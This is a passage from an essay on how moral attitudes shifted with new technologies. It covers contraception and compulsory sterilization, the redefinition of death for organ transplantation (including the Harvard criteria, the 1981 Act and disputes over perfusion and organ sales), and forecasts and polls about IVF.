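Hopster and colleagues suggest one mechanism that could explain such changes. A person's *payoff* from an action includes everything she values, such as money, reputation or another creature's welfare. A technology can change the payoffs without changing her values. In a special case they call a *moral payoff*, people think a practice is wrong, or less than ideal, but feel they would have to give up too much to choose the alternative. If a technology reduces that sacrifice, they can start to act as they already believed they should. People may also avoid asking whether a practice is wrong until they see an alternative to it. Hopster and colleagues' main example is meat substitutes, which could let people who dislike factory farming stop supporting it without giving up the taste of meat.

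The couple described in Resolution 15 fit this idea well. They believed that they should not have another child and that abstinence would harm their marriage. They could act on both beliefs only by using contraception, which did not require them to give up any value they held.

Moral payoffs work less well as an explanation for people who objected to contraception itself. For Gore or Paul VI, a better contraceptive was only a more effective way of doing wrong. Moral payoffs also explain only part of the change in attitudes to premarital sex. The pill made sex before marriage less risky, but many people in 1960 thought it wrong for reasons other than the risk, and their children came to hold different values. The idea helps explain why married couples adopted contraception so readily, but it is much less useful for predicting which further norms would change.

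### Birth control by compulsion

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, had supporters on both sides of the early debate. Gore complained that contraception reduced births mainly among "the better stocks", while some advocates of contraception wanted the poor to use it. Nickel and colleagues note that the pill's promoters had ties to the eugenics movement. Many Black American women distrusted birth control clinics after a long history of white control over Black sexuality, and also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

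Some governments imposed birth control on people without their consent. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. In 1973 a clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, whose mother could not read the consent form. During India's state of emergency, officials carried out about eight million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, many after threats to people's pay, housing or rations. China enforced its one-child policy from 1980 with compulsory sterilization, intrauterine devices and abortions.

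Paul VI had predicted something like this. He asked who would blame a government for using contraception to solve a nation's problems if couples may use it to solve a family's. The danger was real, but officials did not need a permissive view of contraception to coerce people. Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck while federal law still banned contraceptives from the mail. Anyone who defends contraception because the decision belongs to the couple, as the commission's majority did, also has a reason to condemn compulsory sterilization. Paul VI's forecast that men would lose respect for women is harder to test, but the pill did have drawbacks for the women who took it. Hopster and colleagues list side effects, including a higher risk of stroke, and point out that it often left women solely responsible for preventing pregnancy.

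### The verdict in the 2020s

In a 2022 Gallup poll, 92% of Americans said birth control was morally acceptable, the highest figure for any practice on the list. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024 and 2025, more than eight in ten American Catholics said the Church should allow it, but the Church has kept its 1968 teaching against artificial contraception.

The law on contraception is less settled than public opinion. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it should also reconsider *Griswold*. No other justice joined him, but in 2024 a bill to protect contraception under federal law failed in the Senate. Other disputes concern who must pay for it. In spring 2025 the federal government withheld family-planning grants from several providers, including Planned Parenthood affiliates, and a providers' association sued.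 That August a federal judge in Philadelphia struck down rules that had let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their health plans. The Little Sisters of the Poor, Catholic nuns who had fought the coverage requirement for more than a decade, appealed the ruling.

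## Brain death and organ transplantation, 1954 to 2026

Unlike contraception, transplantation requires an organ from someone else's body. From the 1950s, doctors, judges and legislators had to decide whose organs surgeons could take, when, and on what terms. They eventually changed the definition of death, while the older rules about consent and payment changed much less.

### A healthy donor and a scarce machine

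On 23 December 1954, surgeons in Boston took a kidney from Ronald Herrick, a healthy 23-year-old, and put it into his identical twin, Richard, who was dying of kidney disease. Richard's immune system did not reject the kidney because the twins were genetically identical, and he lived another eight years. The lead surgeon, Joseph Murray, was uneasy about the risk to the donor. Countway Library's *Joseph Murray on the First Successful Human Organ Transplant* quotes his recollection that his team had never before "asked a healthy person to accept this magnitude of risk" purely for someone else. *The Ethics of Organ Transplantation* (Jonsen, 2012) quotes him as saying that doctors who ask this make "a basic qualitative shift in our aims".

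Murray's worry did not stop living donation. A person can live with one kidney, and the Boston team had explained the risks to the Herricks several times before the operation. But the worry gave surgeons a reason to prefer dead donors, and for hearts they had no alternative. Organs, however, begin to deteriorate as soon as blood stops flowing through them.

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine in Seattle, devised a U-shaped plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that a dialysis machine could clean the patient's blood twice a week for years, but the city had too few machines. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* reports that the treatment centre could take up to 12 patients when it opened in 1962, and that 60 needed a place. The county medical society appointed seven anonymous volunteers to choose among them: a lawyer,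 a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first ruled out patients who were medically unsuitable and advised the committee to exclude children and anyone over 45. The committee then limited the places to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. It weighed the remaining candidates' age, sex, income, net worth, number of dependants, education, occupation and "future potential". In one discussion that Alexander reconstructed, the surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, and the businessman got a place. She concluded that a candidate had the best chance if he had many children, no money, and few competitors when he fell ill.

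The members also had doubts. The banker told himself that he was choosing subjects for an experiment rather than making a moral choice, but admitted that this was a rationalization. At their first meeting, the members had seriously discussed drawing lots, which would have spared them having to judge anyone's worth.

They never had to settle the question. Home dialysis freed places at the centre, the committee dissolved in 1967, and in 1972 Congress made patients with kidney failure eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The shortage of organs could not be ended so easily with money. In 1984 Congress set up a national system to distribute organs by medical need rather than social worth. Jonsen points out that doctors must still judge whether a patient will keep to the treatment, which leaves room for bias.

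### Donors whose hearts were still beating

In 1963 the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre, who had trained with Murray, took a kidney from a patient whose brain had stopped functioning but whose heart was still beating. *The first organ transplant from a brain-dead donor* (2005) notes that many of his colleagues considered this unethical.

In March 1966, at a London symposium organized by the Ciba Foundation, Alexandre defended removing kidneys from patients whose hearts were still beating. *The 1966 Ciba Symposium on Transplantation Ethics* (Ross and Thistlethwaite, 2016) calls the symposium the first international meeting of its kind. Alexandre treated a patient as dead if the pupils were fully dilated, the reflexes were absent, the patient could not breathe unaided, the EEG was flat, and the blood pressure was falling despite increasing doses of drugs. The American surgeon Thomas Starzl doubted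 that anyone on his team would accept a person as dead while the heart was beating. The British surgeon Roy Calne found the criteria medically persuasive but thought that, by the traditional definition of death, Alexandre was removing kidneys from living people.

The public had the same fear. A commentator quoted in *Crossing the Rubicon*, a history of death in the early transplant years, thought laypeople worried most that surgeons might take organs from people who were not quite dead.

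The most famous transplant of the period did not depend on brain death. On 3 December 1967, in Cape Town, Christiaan Barnard gave Louis Washkansky the heart of Denise Darvall, a young woman who had been hit by a car. Jonsen writes that the heart was still beating, but *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009) gives a more detailed account. South Africa had no law on brain death, so as a precaution Barnard invited the state's forensic pathologist into the operating room. The team switched off Darvall's ventilator there, and her heart stopped. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, a review from July 2026, the medical examiner pronounced her dead after five minutes without electrical activity in the heart. Barnard's assistants opened her chest only after she was pronounced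 dead.

Washkansky died of pneumonia after 18 days. Surgeons around the world nevertheless performed 102 heart transplants in 1968, and only 19 of those patients lived for a year. Most hospitals then stopped. Jonsen praises this pause as "a genuine ethical action", because surgeons waited until the operation could benefit patients. Barnard argued in 1970 that stopping would be unethical. Cape Town, Stanford and two other centres continued, and the surgeons who had paused benefited from their work on rejection, which helped make heart transplants routine.

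In the United States, doctors risked prosecution or a lawsuit. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury, about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts that the doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead because his brain had stopped functioning. No American court had accepted that definition before, and it had no firm legal basis when the surgeons operated.

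### The Harvard criteria

In September 1967, three months before Barnard's operation, Henry K. Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, asked Robert Ebert, the dean of Harvard Medical School, for a meeting about "the hopelessly unconscious patient". Ebert formed a committee of thirteen. Most were doctors, including Murray and John Merrill, his partner in the 1954 transplant, but the committee also had a lawyer, a historian and a theologian.

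Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* appeared in August 1968. The committee proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, and listed four signs of it:

1. The patient is completely unaware and unresponsive. Even intense pain produces no groan, no movement of a limb and no quickening of the breath.
2. The patient does not move or breathe. Doctors watch for at least an hour, and they switch off a ventilator for three minutes to look for any effort to breathe.
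3. The patient has no reflexes. The pupils are fixed and dilated, the eyes do not move when a doctor turns the head or puts ice water in the ears, and there is no blinking or swallowing. Tapping a tendon usually has no effect.
4. The EEG is flat for at least ten minutes. This confirms the diagnosis, but doctors without the equipment could rely on the other signs.

Doctors had to repeat every test at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and drugs such as barbiturates, since either can produce the same signs. Unlike Alexandre, the Harvard committee did not require falling blood pressure, so its criteria also covered patients whose circulation was stable, not only those whose bodies were already failing.

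The committee gave two reasons for a new definition. One was the burden on these patients, their families, hospitals and other people who needed the beds. The other was that "obsolete criteria" could cause controversy over obtaining organs.

The Harvard committee also considered the law. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas had heard a case about a couple in a car crash. The husband died at once, and the wife lay unconscious for 17 days before she died. The petitioner claimed that both had died at the same moment, but the court replied that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." The committee therefore told doctors to declare death before switching off the ventilator, so that they would not be switching it off while the law still counted the patient as alive. It also recommended that transplant doctors take no part in the declaration, and that nobody force the family to make the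 decision.

### Was the new definition written to obtain organs?

*Seeking an ethical and legal way of procuring transplantable organs* states a longstanding criticism: organs from people who are indisputably dead are useless for most transplants, so doctors redefined death to avoid admitting that they were taking organs from the dying.

De Georgia (2014), in *History of brain death as death*, thinks this account is wrong. In 1954, months before the Herrick transplant, the Boston neurologist Robert Schwab examined a comatose patient with no reflexes, no breathing and a flat EEG. Colleagues switched off the ventilator and pronounced the patient dead. Schwab published criteria in 1963 and later reported on 90 such patients, none of whom survived. Beecher, who had long argued that doctors must protect patients from harmful research, regarded transplantation as experimental and thought futile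 treatment violated a patient's rights. Murray himself wrote to Beecher that the dying patient and the need for organs were separate problems.

In the next paragraph of the letter, Murray asked, "Can society afford to lose organs that are now being buried?" and described patients "stacked up" in hospitals waiting for kidneys. Another letter, which several historians quote, is more awkward for the committee's defenders. In it, Ebert objected to a draft of the report that referred to a great need for the organs of the hopelessly comatose. He said this suggested a wish to redefine death in order to obtain organs, and proposed the milder wording about controversy that the committee eventually published.

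*A change of heart and a change of mind* (1997), a study of the committee's files and the Ciba proceedings, concludes that transplant interests were particularly influential in shaping the final criteria, and that kidneys perhaps mattered more than hearts. The timing fits, since Beecher approached Ebert before anyone had transplanted a human heart. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* likewise disputes the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks's conclusion that transplantation was not the main motive.

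The two archival histories conflict less than they appear to, because De Georgia mostly explains where the concept came from, while the 1997 study explains how the committee settled its final form. The committee's members disagreed about whether to call these patients dead. Schwab, who had studied them longest, urged Beecher, "Do not attempt to redefine death." Murray, the transplant surgeon, crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy of a draft and wrote "death". Beecher wavered, and the published title refers only to coma, but the text calls a permanently nonfunctioning organ dead "for all practical purposes".

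Doctors who wanted only to free a bed also had some reason to declare a patient dead. Clinton notes that doctors had no consistently accepted way to withdraw a ventilator from a living comatose patient until 1976, when a New Jersey court decided the case of Karen Ann Quinlan and let someone else make that choice for a patient. After that ruling, doctors could stop treating a hopeless patient without declaring her dead, but they still had to declare her dead before removing her beating heart. Whatever the committee's motives in 1968, organ donation has since become the main practical reason for keeping the definition.

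### The 1981 Act and the dead donor rule

Kansas passed the first statute recognizing brain death in 1970, at the request of the University of Kansas transplant programme. Beecher opposed such laws because he feared they would restrict a fast-changing field. Other states followed with different wording, and doctors used different tests. In a survey of more than 400 neurologists, 15% still wanted to wait for the heart and lungs to stop.

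Philosophers disagreed about how much of the brain had to fail before a person was dead. Robert Veatch argued that permanent loss of consciousness was enough, because consciousness is the essential feature of a human being. On his view, a patient could be dead while breathing unaided. Richard Roelofs replied that a frog without its cerebrum is plainly still alive, and that he saw no reason to treat a human being differently. Elizabeth Linehan added that treating a living person as a corpse was a worse mistake than the reverse, and that nobody could be sure consciousness had gone while any of the brain still worked. At the other extreme from Veatch, the neonatologist Paul Byrne held that doctors could not prove that a loss of function was permanent unless the whole brain had been destroyed.

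In 1981 a commission set up to advise the president and Congress chose a position between Veatch's and Byrne's. Under its model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead once circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or once the whole brain, including the brain stem, has irreversibly lost all its functions. The commission compared these standards to two windows into the same room. Doctors normally check heartbeat and breathing, but when a ventilator makes those signs unreliable, they have to examine the brain instead.

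The comparison works only if the loss of heart and lung function and the loss of brain function are signs of the same thing. The commission argued that they are, because the brain integrates the body. Without the brain, it reasoned, the organs soon stop working as a whole, and an organism that no longer works as a whole is dead. Clinton emphasizes that the drafters left the philosophy behind the definition out of the statute so that more states would pass it. They largely succeeded. Jonsen writes that every state adopted the commission's definition, but Clinton counts 37 that have passed the Act itself. The rest recognize brain death in different wording. *Death pluralism* reports that at least 83 countries have protocols for diagnosing brain death.

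The Act determines who counts as dead but does not mention organs. Surgeons also follow the *dead donor rule*, which allows them to take vital organs only from people who are already dead. The rule expresses the old prohibition on killing one patient to save another. Because the Act counts a brain-dead donor as dead, a surgeon can remove the donor's beating heart without breaking that prohibition.

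### Bodies that kept going

In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a review of brain-dead patients whose bodies had survived unexpectedly long. He found about 175 who had lasted at least a week, including one who had lasted more than 14 years. Some had gone home on ventilators. The patients tended to become more stable after the first weeks, and younger ones lasted longer. Shewmon concluded that damage elsewhere in the body explained most of the early collapses. He also concluded that a patient with only the brain destroyed was fatally injured and deeply comatose, but not yet dead.

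In the best-known dispute over brain death, doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead in December 2013 after complications from a tonsillectomy. Her parents rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, whose law allows religious objections to brain death. She grew, went through puberty, and died of liver failure in June 2018.

These cases seriously damage the commission's 1981 argument, which relied on the claim that a body without a functioning brain soon stops working as a whole. They show that this is not always true, but they do not show that patients recover. In Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky*, the physician and ethicist Robert Truog says that nobody correctly diagnosed as brain-dead has ever regained any neurological function. One neurologist thought that McMath had shown signs of consciousness, but others did not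 confirm it. If he was right, doctors need better tests, but that is a separate question from whether a correctly diagnosed patient is dead.

Defenders of the whole-brain standard have had to change their argument. In *Brain Death and Human Organismal Integration*, Moschella (2016) asks whether a body on life support might be a collection of living parts that coordinate without forming an organism. This is hard to accept in McMath's case, because puberty required coordinated changes across her whole body over several years.

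*Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2009), by the President's Council on Bioethics, admitted that the argument from integration had failed and proposed a different one. It argued that a living thing must do the work of keeping itself alive through exchanges with its surroundings, and that humans do this by being conscious and by being driven to breathe. A patient in a vegetative state who breathes unaided is therefore alive, as is a conscious person whom paralysis prevents from breathing. Only someone who has lost both capacities is dead. Shewmon's evidence does not count against this definition, but it is suspiciously convenient that doctors were already testing for these two capacities. The council does not give a compelling reason to count the drive to breathe and ignore growth or healing, which are also ways a body maintains itself.

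Truog accepts Shewmon's facts but keeps the definition. He holds that brain death is not biological death but is still a reasonable place to draw a line, because it lets a family know that their relative is never coming back and it permits donation. He and his colleagues have called it a legal fiction, something the law treats as true because doing so is useful. The strongest evidence for his view is that the underlying theory seems to matter little to doctors. In a survey cited by De Georgia, even neurologists had no consistent reason for regarding brain death as death.

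On Truog's view, surgeons have been taking hearts from people who were biologically alive. He accepts this because donation has saved or improved hundreds of thousands of lives. The council held instead that if the whole-brain standard has no sound basis, surgeons must stop taking organs from donors with beating hearts. Shewmon also saw a possible way to continue transplantation, by waiting until the heart has been stopped long enough that it will certainly not restart by itself.

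### The stalled revision and restarted circulation

In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, the body of state-appointed lawyers that publishes the Act, set out to revise it. The Act requires the loss of *all* brain functions, but some patients who meet the medical criteria still produce hormones under the brain's control. The drafters also had to decide whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". They could not agree, and in 2023 they paused the work indefinitely. Clinton blames the ambiguities on the original drafters, who avoided the philosophical questions, and wants a clearer statute. But the attempt to address those questions failed, which suggests that agreement was possible in 1981 because the drafters avoided them.

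The choice between "irreversible" and "permanent" matters most for donors who are not brain-dead. In *donation after circulatory death*, the family of a dying patient decides to withdraw life support. After the heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes before declaring death, and surgeons then remove the organs. Doctors might still be able to restart the heart during those minutes, so the loss of circulation may not yet be irreversible, but it is permanent because nobody will try to reverse it.

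*Normothermic regional perfusion* shows this difference clearly. After the declaration of death, surgeons insert tubes into the donor's large blood vessels and connect them to a machine that warms and oxygenates the blood and pumps it back. The abdominal version restores circulation only to organs such as the liver and kidneys, and the heart stays still. The thoraco-abdominal version also supplies the chest, and the heart starts beating again in the donor's body. Surgeons clamp the arteries to the brain so that it receives no blood. Perfusion reduces damage to the organs and lets surgeons check how well they work before removing them.

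Supporters argue that the person has already died, that the machine only preserves organs, and that without blood the brain cannot recover. Critics see a contradiction in declaring the donor dead because circulation has irreversibly stopped and then restarting it. And if the donor is dead only because blood will never again reach the brain, the surgeons help ensure that by placing the clamps. In 2021 the American College of Physicians called for a pause in the practice.

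*The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation*, an essay reposted by Philosophy News, reports that some hospital staff feel pressured by organ procurement organizations, the regional bodies that arrange donation, to take part in procedures they don't fully understand or endorse. It describes a practice that has spread quickly with little public discussion and almost no regulation. It also describes portable machines that sustain a heart after surgeons have removed it. With these machines, surgeons can revive the heart without restarting the donor's circulation.

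A more basic fear, that doctors would remove organs from patients who were not yet dead, returned in 2025. That July, the US Department of Health and Human Services published an investigation of the procurement organization serving Kentucky and parts of neighbouring states. The department had reviewed 351 cases in which donation was authorized but did not go ahead. It found worrying features in 103 of them, and at least 28 patients who may not have been dead when procurement began. In a 2021 case that had prompted scrutiny, a Kentucky man, Anthony Thomas Hoover, moved and cried as staff prepared to remove his organs. Doctors called off the operation and he survived. In September 2025 the department moved to decertify a different procurement organization, in Miami.

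These allegations mainly concerned donation after circulatory death and whether staff had ignored signs that patients were waking. They did not show that the definition of brain death was wrong, but many people were alarmed regardless and withdrew from the national donor registry. In July, the month of the Kentucky findings, three New York doctors had argued in the *New York Times* for extending the definition of death to irreversibly comatose patients on life support, partly to obtain more organs. They revived something close to Veatch's proposal and openly gave a reason that Ebert had asked Beecher to tone down.

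### Giving, selling and swapping

Organs remained scarce even after surgeons could take them from brain-dead donors whose hearts were still beating. According to Jonsen, surgeons obtained organs from only about 2,000 such donors in the United States in 1984, while perhaps 50,000 patients could have benefited. Paying donors was an obvious way to get more organs. In 1983 a Virginia doctor who had lost his licence proposed a business that would buy kidneys, including from poor people abroad, and sell them to Americans. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which made it a crime to buy or sell an organ for "valuable consideration".

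A federal task force set up under the Act endorsed the ban. It wanted to keep the healthy poor from being exploited and to give rich and poor patients an equal chance of a transplant. Supporters of payment object that the surgeon, the hospital and the recipient all gain from a transplant, while the law requires only the donor to act for nothing. They add that adults may accept dangerous jobs for money. The ban has survived, though in one experiment Americans became more willing to accept payment for organs after reading how it might relieve the shortage.

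Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. A patients' association matches buyers with sellers, the government pays the seller a fixed sum, and the buyer usually adds more. Supporters say the system had eliminated the waiting list by 1999, but critics dispute this. Most sellers are poor. When the Iranian urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 of them for a study published in 2001, most said they would not do it again. His results make the task force's fear look reasonable, though they do not show that every paid system would exploit its donors. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a system could shorten the waiting list and also leave its sellers worse off.

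Kidney exchange avoids this conflict. Suppose two women each want to give a kidney to their own husband but have the wrong blood type. If each is compatible with the other's husband, they can swap. Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a swap at the same time, because otherwise one couple could receive a kidney and then back out, and nobody can legally force a donor to go through with an operation. In the 2000s, Alvin Roth and other economists designed methods for finding such matches in large pools of patients. An unpaid donor with no particular recipient in mind can also start a chain by giving to one patient, whose partner gives to the next. The operations in a chain don't have to be simultaneous, because if a donor backs out, the couple expecting that kidney still has one to offer.

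A kidney exchange resembles a sale, because each donor gives a kidney on the understanding that someone she loves will get something valuable, another kidney. American hospitals had been arranging exchanges since 2000, but some doubted that the 1984 Act allowed them. In March 2007 the Justice Department advised that it did, and in December Congress amended the Act to say so. The change met little resistance. An exchange offers poor people no money for a kidney and gives rich patients no way to outbid others. Like the requirement of insurable interest in the eighteenth century, the amendment let people use a new option without the features they had objected to.

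People have been much less willing to give up control over their own bodies. *Forging a fit between technology and morality* (Swierstra, van de Bovenkamp and Trappenburg, 2010) describes a "moral stand-still" in the Dutch debate over organ donation, in which the principles of bodily integrity and self-determination hardly changed although they contributed to the shortage of donors. This stand-still led people to look for technical ways around the shortage and to reinterpret parts of morality that seemed more flexible.

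Scarcity alone does not predict which moral rules will give way. Doctors and legislators moved the boundary between life and death within a generation, while the Dutch kept asking for permission to take organs, although many people in 1954 would probably have thought that boundary more secure than a rule about consent forms. Supporters of the new definition of death could present it as a medical finding that left the prohibition on killing untouched, but nobody could plausibly describe taking organs from unwilling people as respect for their wishes.

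The Netherlands has since broadened what counts as consent to organ donation. Under a law in force since July 2020, the authorities write to adults who have not registered a choice. If someone still does not answer, the authorities record that the person has no objection to donation. Anyone can change their entry at any time, and relatives can stop the donation if they can show that the person would not have wanted it.

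## In vitro fertilization: what was predicted and what people came to think, 1923 to 2026

People had been arguing about in vitro fertilization (IVF) for half a century before it worked, whereas the ventilator took doctors by surprise. In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. By then several writers had published predictions specific enough to check. Pollsters asked Americans about the idea nine years before the birth and again within two weeks of it.

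### Forecasts from the 1920s and 1930s

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, a book based on his 1923 lecture, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane quoted from an imaginary essay by a student 150 years later. In the essay, two scientists produce the first child by *ectogenesis*, growth entirely outside the womb, in 1951. The pope condemns the practice in 1960, and by 1968 France is producing 60,000 such children a year. In the student's time, fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman", and only a small number of superior men and women become the ancestors of the next generation.

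Haldane also predicted how people would react. He wrote that "every biological invention is a perversion", meaning that nearly every one would seem indecent and unnatural to anyone who had never heard of it. His example was milk, which people take from a cow and drink or leave to rot into cheese, yet regard as thoroughly wholesome. He thought such an invention tends to end as "a ritual supported by unquestioned beliefs and prejudices".

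Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) described a world state that grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into castes before birth. It was a satire set centuries ahead, so it cannot be judged as a forecast, but journalists adopted its title as a phrase. *A Brief Outline of the History of Human In-Vitro Fertilization* (Biggers and Racowsky) describes the press reaction after the Harvard biologist Gregory Pincus reported fertilizing rabbit eggs outside the body. In March 1936 a *New York Times* writer speculated that women in poor health might hire "host-mothers" to carry their children, and that in a country keen on eugenics one woman might have twelve children a year this way. The next day the newspaper published a hostile editorial titled "Brave New World".

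In 1937 John Rock, a Boston doctor, made the most accurate and least dramatic forecast of the period. In an anonymous editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he suggested that surgeons might collect a ripe human egg through a viewing instrument and fertilize it in glass, which he called a boon for "the barren woman with closed tubes". Biggers and Racowsky think he may have withheld his name to avoid the trouble Pincus had had at Harvard.

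### The warnings of around 1970

In 1969 the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe reported the early stages of fertilization in human eggs outside the body. According to Lantos in *IVF, Culture Wars, and "Joy"*, 282 women took part in Edwards and Steptoe's attempts to produce a pregnancy over the next nine years. Almost none conceived, and some had life-threatening complications.

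Lantos reports that James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, assumed that IVF babies would have birth defects and that doctors would need to end their lives. The theologian Paul Ramsey objected that the children could not consent to the risk. Leon Kass, a doctor who later defended repugnance as a guide to moral judgment, asked in the title of a 1971 article whether IVF amounted to "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn".

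Willard Gaylin, a bioethicist, was more concerned with what would follow if IVF succeeded. In a 1972 *New York Times Magazine* article, he worried that parents would choose the sex of their embryos and screen them for disease, that some women would carry other women's eggs or pay someone else to carry theirs, and that cloned people would soon appear.

Another question was what doctors owed to the embryos they did not use. The ethicist LeRoy Walters summarized the arguments in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a volume prepared for the US health department. Kass was unsure about the moral status of an early embryo, but he pointed out that it is alive, that it develops continuously into a child, and that in IVF somebody has created it on purpose. André Hellegers and Richard McCormick argued that when human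 life is at stake and we are unsure how to value it, we should generally give it the benefit of the doubt. Edwards replied that many people already accept intrauterine devices, which almost certainly expel embryos, and that a human being acquires rights gradually during development. The comparison with intrauterine devices shows that people who accepted them were inconsistent if they objected to IVF on behalf of embryos, but it does not apply to Catholics who rejected the devices too.

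Ramsey wrote that anyone who believes an individual human life begins at any time before birth must regard IVF as immoral from the start, because the doctor has to be willing to discard the failures.

### What Americans told the pollsters

Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* reports that in a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The article doesn't give the full question or the percentage.

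Over the following years the US government imposed a moratorium on federal funding for IVF research, and Congress considered banning the research. Most people were not paying attention. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that only "small and knowledgeable elites" had been concerned, and that even the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, had published no article on human IVF between 1970 and the birth of Louise Brown.

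Gallup began interviewing adults on 4 August 1978, ten days after the birth of an English baby conceived outside her mother's body. Of the 2,684 people questioned, 93% already knew of the baby, according to Kiefer in *Gallup Brain*. The interviewers explained that the doctor had fertilized the egg with sperm from the woman's husband, and that the embryo "grew inside the woman and was born like other babies". They then said that some people opposed "this kind of operation because they feel it is 'not natural'", while others favoured it because "it would allow a husband and wife to have a child" when they otherwise could not. Asked which view came closer to their own, 60% of respondents favoured the operation, 27% opposed it and 13% had no opinion. When asked about using it themselves, 53% said they would be willing.

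Support varied with education. Some 74% of people with a college education were in favour, while 51% of those who had only been to grade school were opposed. Catholics favoured the operation by 56% to 32%, although their Church had called it illicit.

In the same week, the Harris organization telephoned 1,501 American women for *Parents* magazine and asked much more detailed questions. Its results, also in the Ethics Advisory Board's volume, show how conditional the approval was:

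| Question put to women, August 1978 | Result |
|---|---|
| Approve of the procedure used for Louise Brown | 52% approve, 24% disapprove |
| Should be available to married couples who cannot otherwise have children | 85% yes |
| Should be available to unmarried couples living together who cannot have children | 21% yes |
| Should be available to lesbians or homosexuals | 11% yes |
| Prohibit until further testing shows the effect on birth defects | 63% yes |
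| Spend federal money on further research | 42% in favour, 50% opposed |
| Let doctors fertilize several eggs and discard all but the one they insert | 45% yes, 40% no |

Gallup claimed in its report that most Americans would approve of government funding for IVF research, but its published questions had not mentioned funding. When Harris mentioned it in a poll, half the women were opposed.

The public's objections also differed from the experts'. Walters ranked twelve issues by how often they appeared in the ethical literature. Risk to the child came first, and whether IVF was natural came ninth. Among the women who disapproved, the most common reason was that IVF was unnatural (47%), followed by moral or religious reasons (30%).

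### Did disgust turn into approval?

Reason magazine describes the public response to IVF as "initial fear and loathing followed by a warm embrace", and predicts that people will come to accept genetic enhancement in the same way. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of human cloning and "designer babies", replies that commentators are rewriting history to make this prediction. It says the public reacted with "fascination and approval" in 1978, and so had no early disgust to get over.

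The two polls asked different questions, so they can't support either account as a before-and-after comparison. In 1969 Harris asked about God's will and a procedure that nobody had carried out successfully. In 1978 Gallup asked about a healthy baby and a married couple, and gave respondents a sympathetic reason to say yes and a fairly weak one to say no. A person could consistently have told Harris that test-tube babies were against God's will and told Gallup that the Browns should be allowed to have one. Many of the Catholics who approved in 1978 were evidently willing to differ from their Church.

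The Center for Genetics and Society is right about 1978, but the approval it cites came after the birth, so it cannot rule out a real change in the previous nine years. Some change seems likely, since the birth of a healthy girl showed that at least one child conceived this way did not have the deformities Watson had feared. The better-documented hostility before 1978 came from theologians, scientists, politicians and funding bodies, not from ordinary people. Reason treats the hostility of all these groups as one public mood, which makes the reversal look larger than the evidence supports.

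### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What had happened by 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane: a child grown outside the womb by 1951, and 60,000 a year in France by 1968 | The first IVF birth came in 1978, and every baby still develops in a woman's womb | Failed |
| Haldane: under 30% of British children "born of woman" by the 2070s | No child has yet been born any other way | Not yet due, but unlikely |
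| Haldane: a selected few become the parents of the next generation | Parents can choose among their own embryos, but no country chooses the parents | Failed, except that selection exists |
| *New York Times* writer: hired "host-mothers" | Paid surrogacy exists, but not the twelve children a year | Partly true |
| Rock: a treatment for women with blocked tubes | Doctors use IVF routinely for infertility | True |
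| Watson: babies so damaged that doctors would have to end their lives | More than a million IVF babies had been born by 2003, and IVF became standard medicine | Failed |
| Gaylin: embryo selection, donor eggs, surrogacy and cloned people | All are in use except cloning | Mostly true |

The forecasters predicted what people could do with IVF better than how many would do it or who would decide. According to the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper citing federal figures, IVF accounts for about 2% of American births. Haldane and Huxley imagined whole societies reorganizing reproduction, but couples went to clinics because they wanted a child, and the uses that Gaylin feared spread through their individual choices. Edwards hoped for more than that, saying in 1999 that it would soon be "a sin of parents" to have a child with a serious genetic disease.

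Watson's prediction failed even though, as Lantos notes, many IVF babies do have congenital abnormalities. Ramsey's objection about consent was not a prediction, and Louise Brown's good health does not show that it was right to take the risk. Edwards could not have known in advance that she would be healthy, and he later remarked that he would probably still be in jail if the babies had not been normal. Lantos thinks most ethics boards today would reject the experiment as too risky.

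Haldane's claim about perversion is half right. Many people called IVF unnatural, and a woman from Missouri complained to Harvard's president that work like Rock's interfered with the laws of nature and so with the laws of God. But the *Boston Globe* had welcomed the same work on its front page in 1944, and most Americans approved of IVF within two weeks of the first birth. Americans still disagree about what should happen to spare embryos, so IVF has not ended in the "unquestioned beliefs" Haldane predicted.

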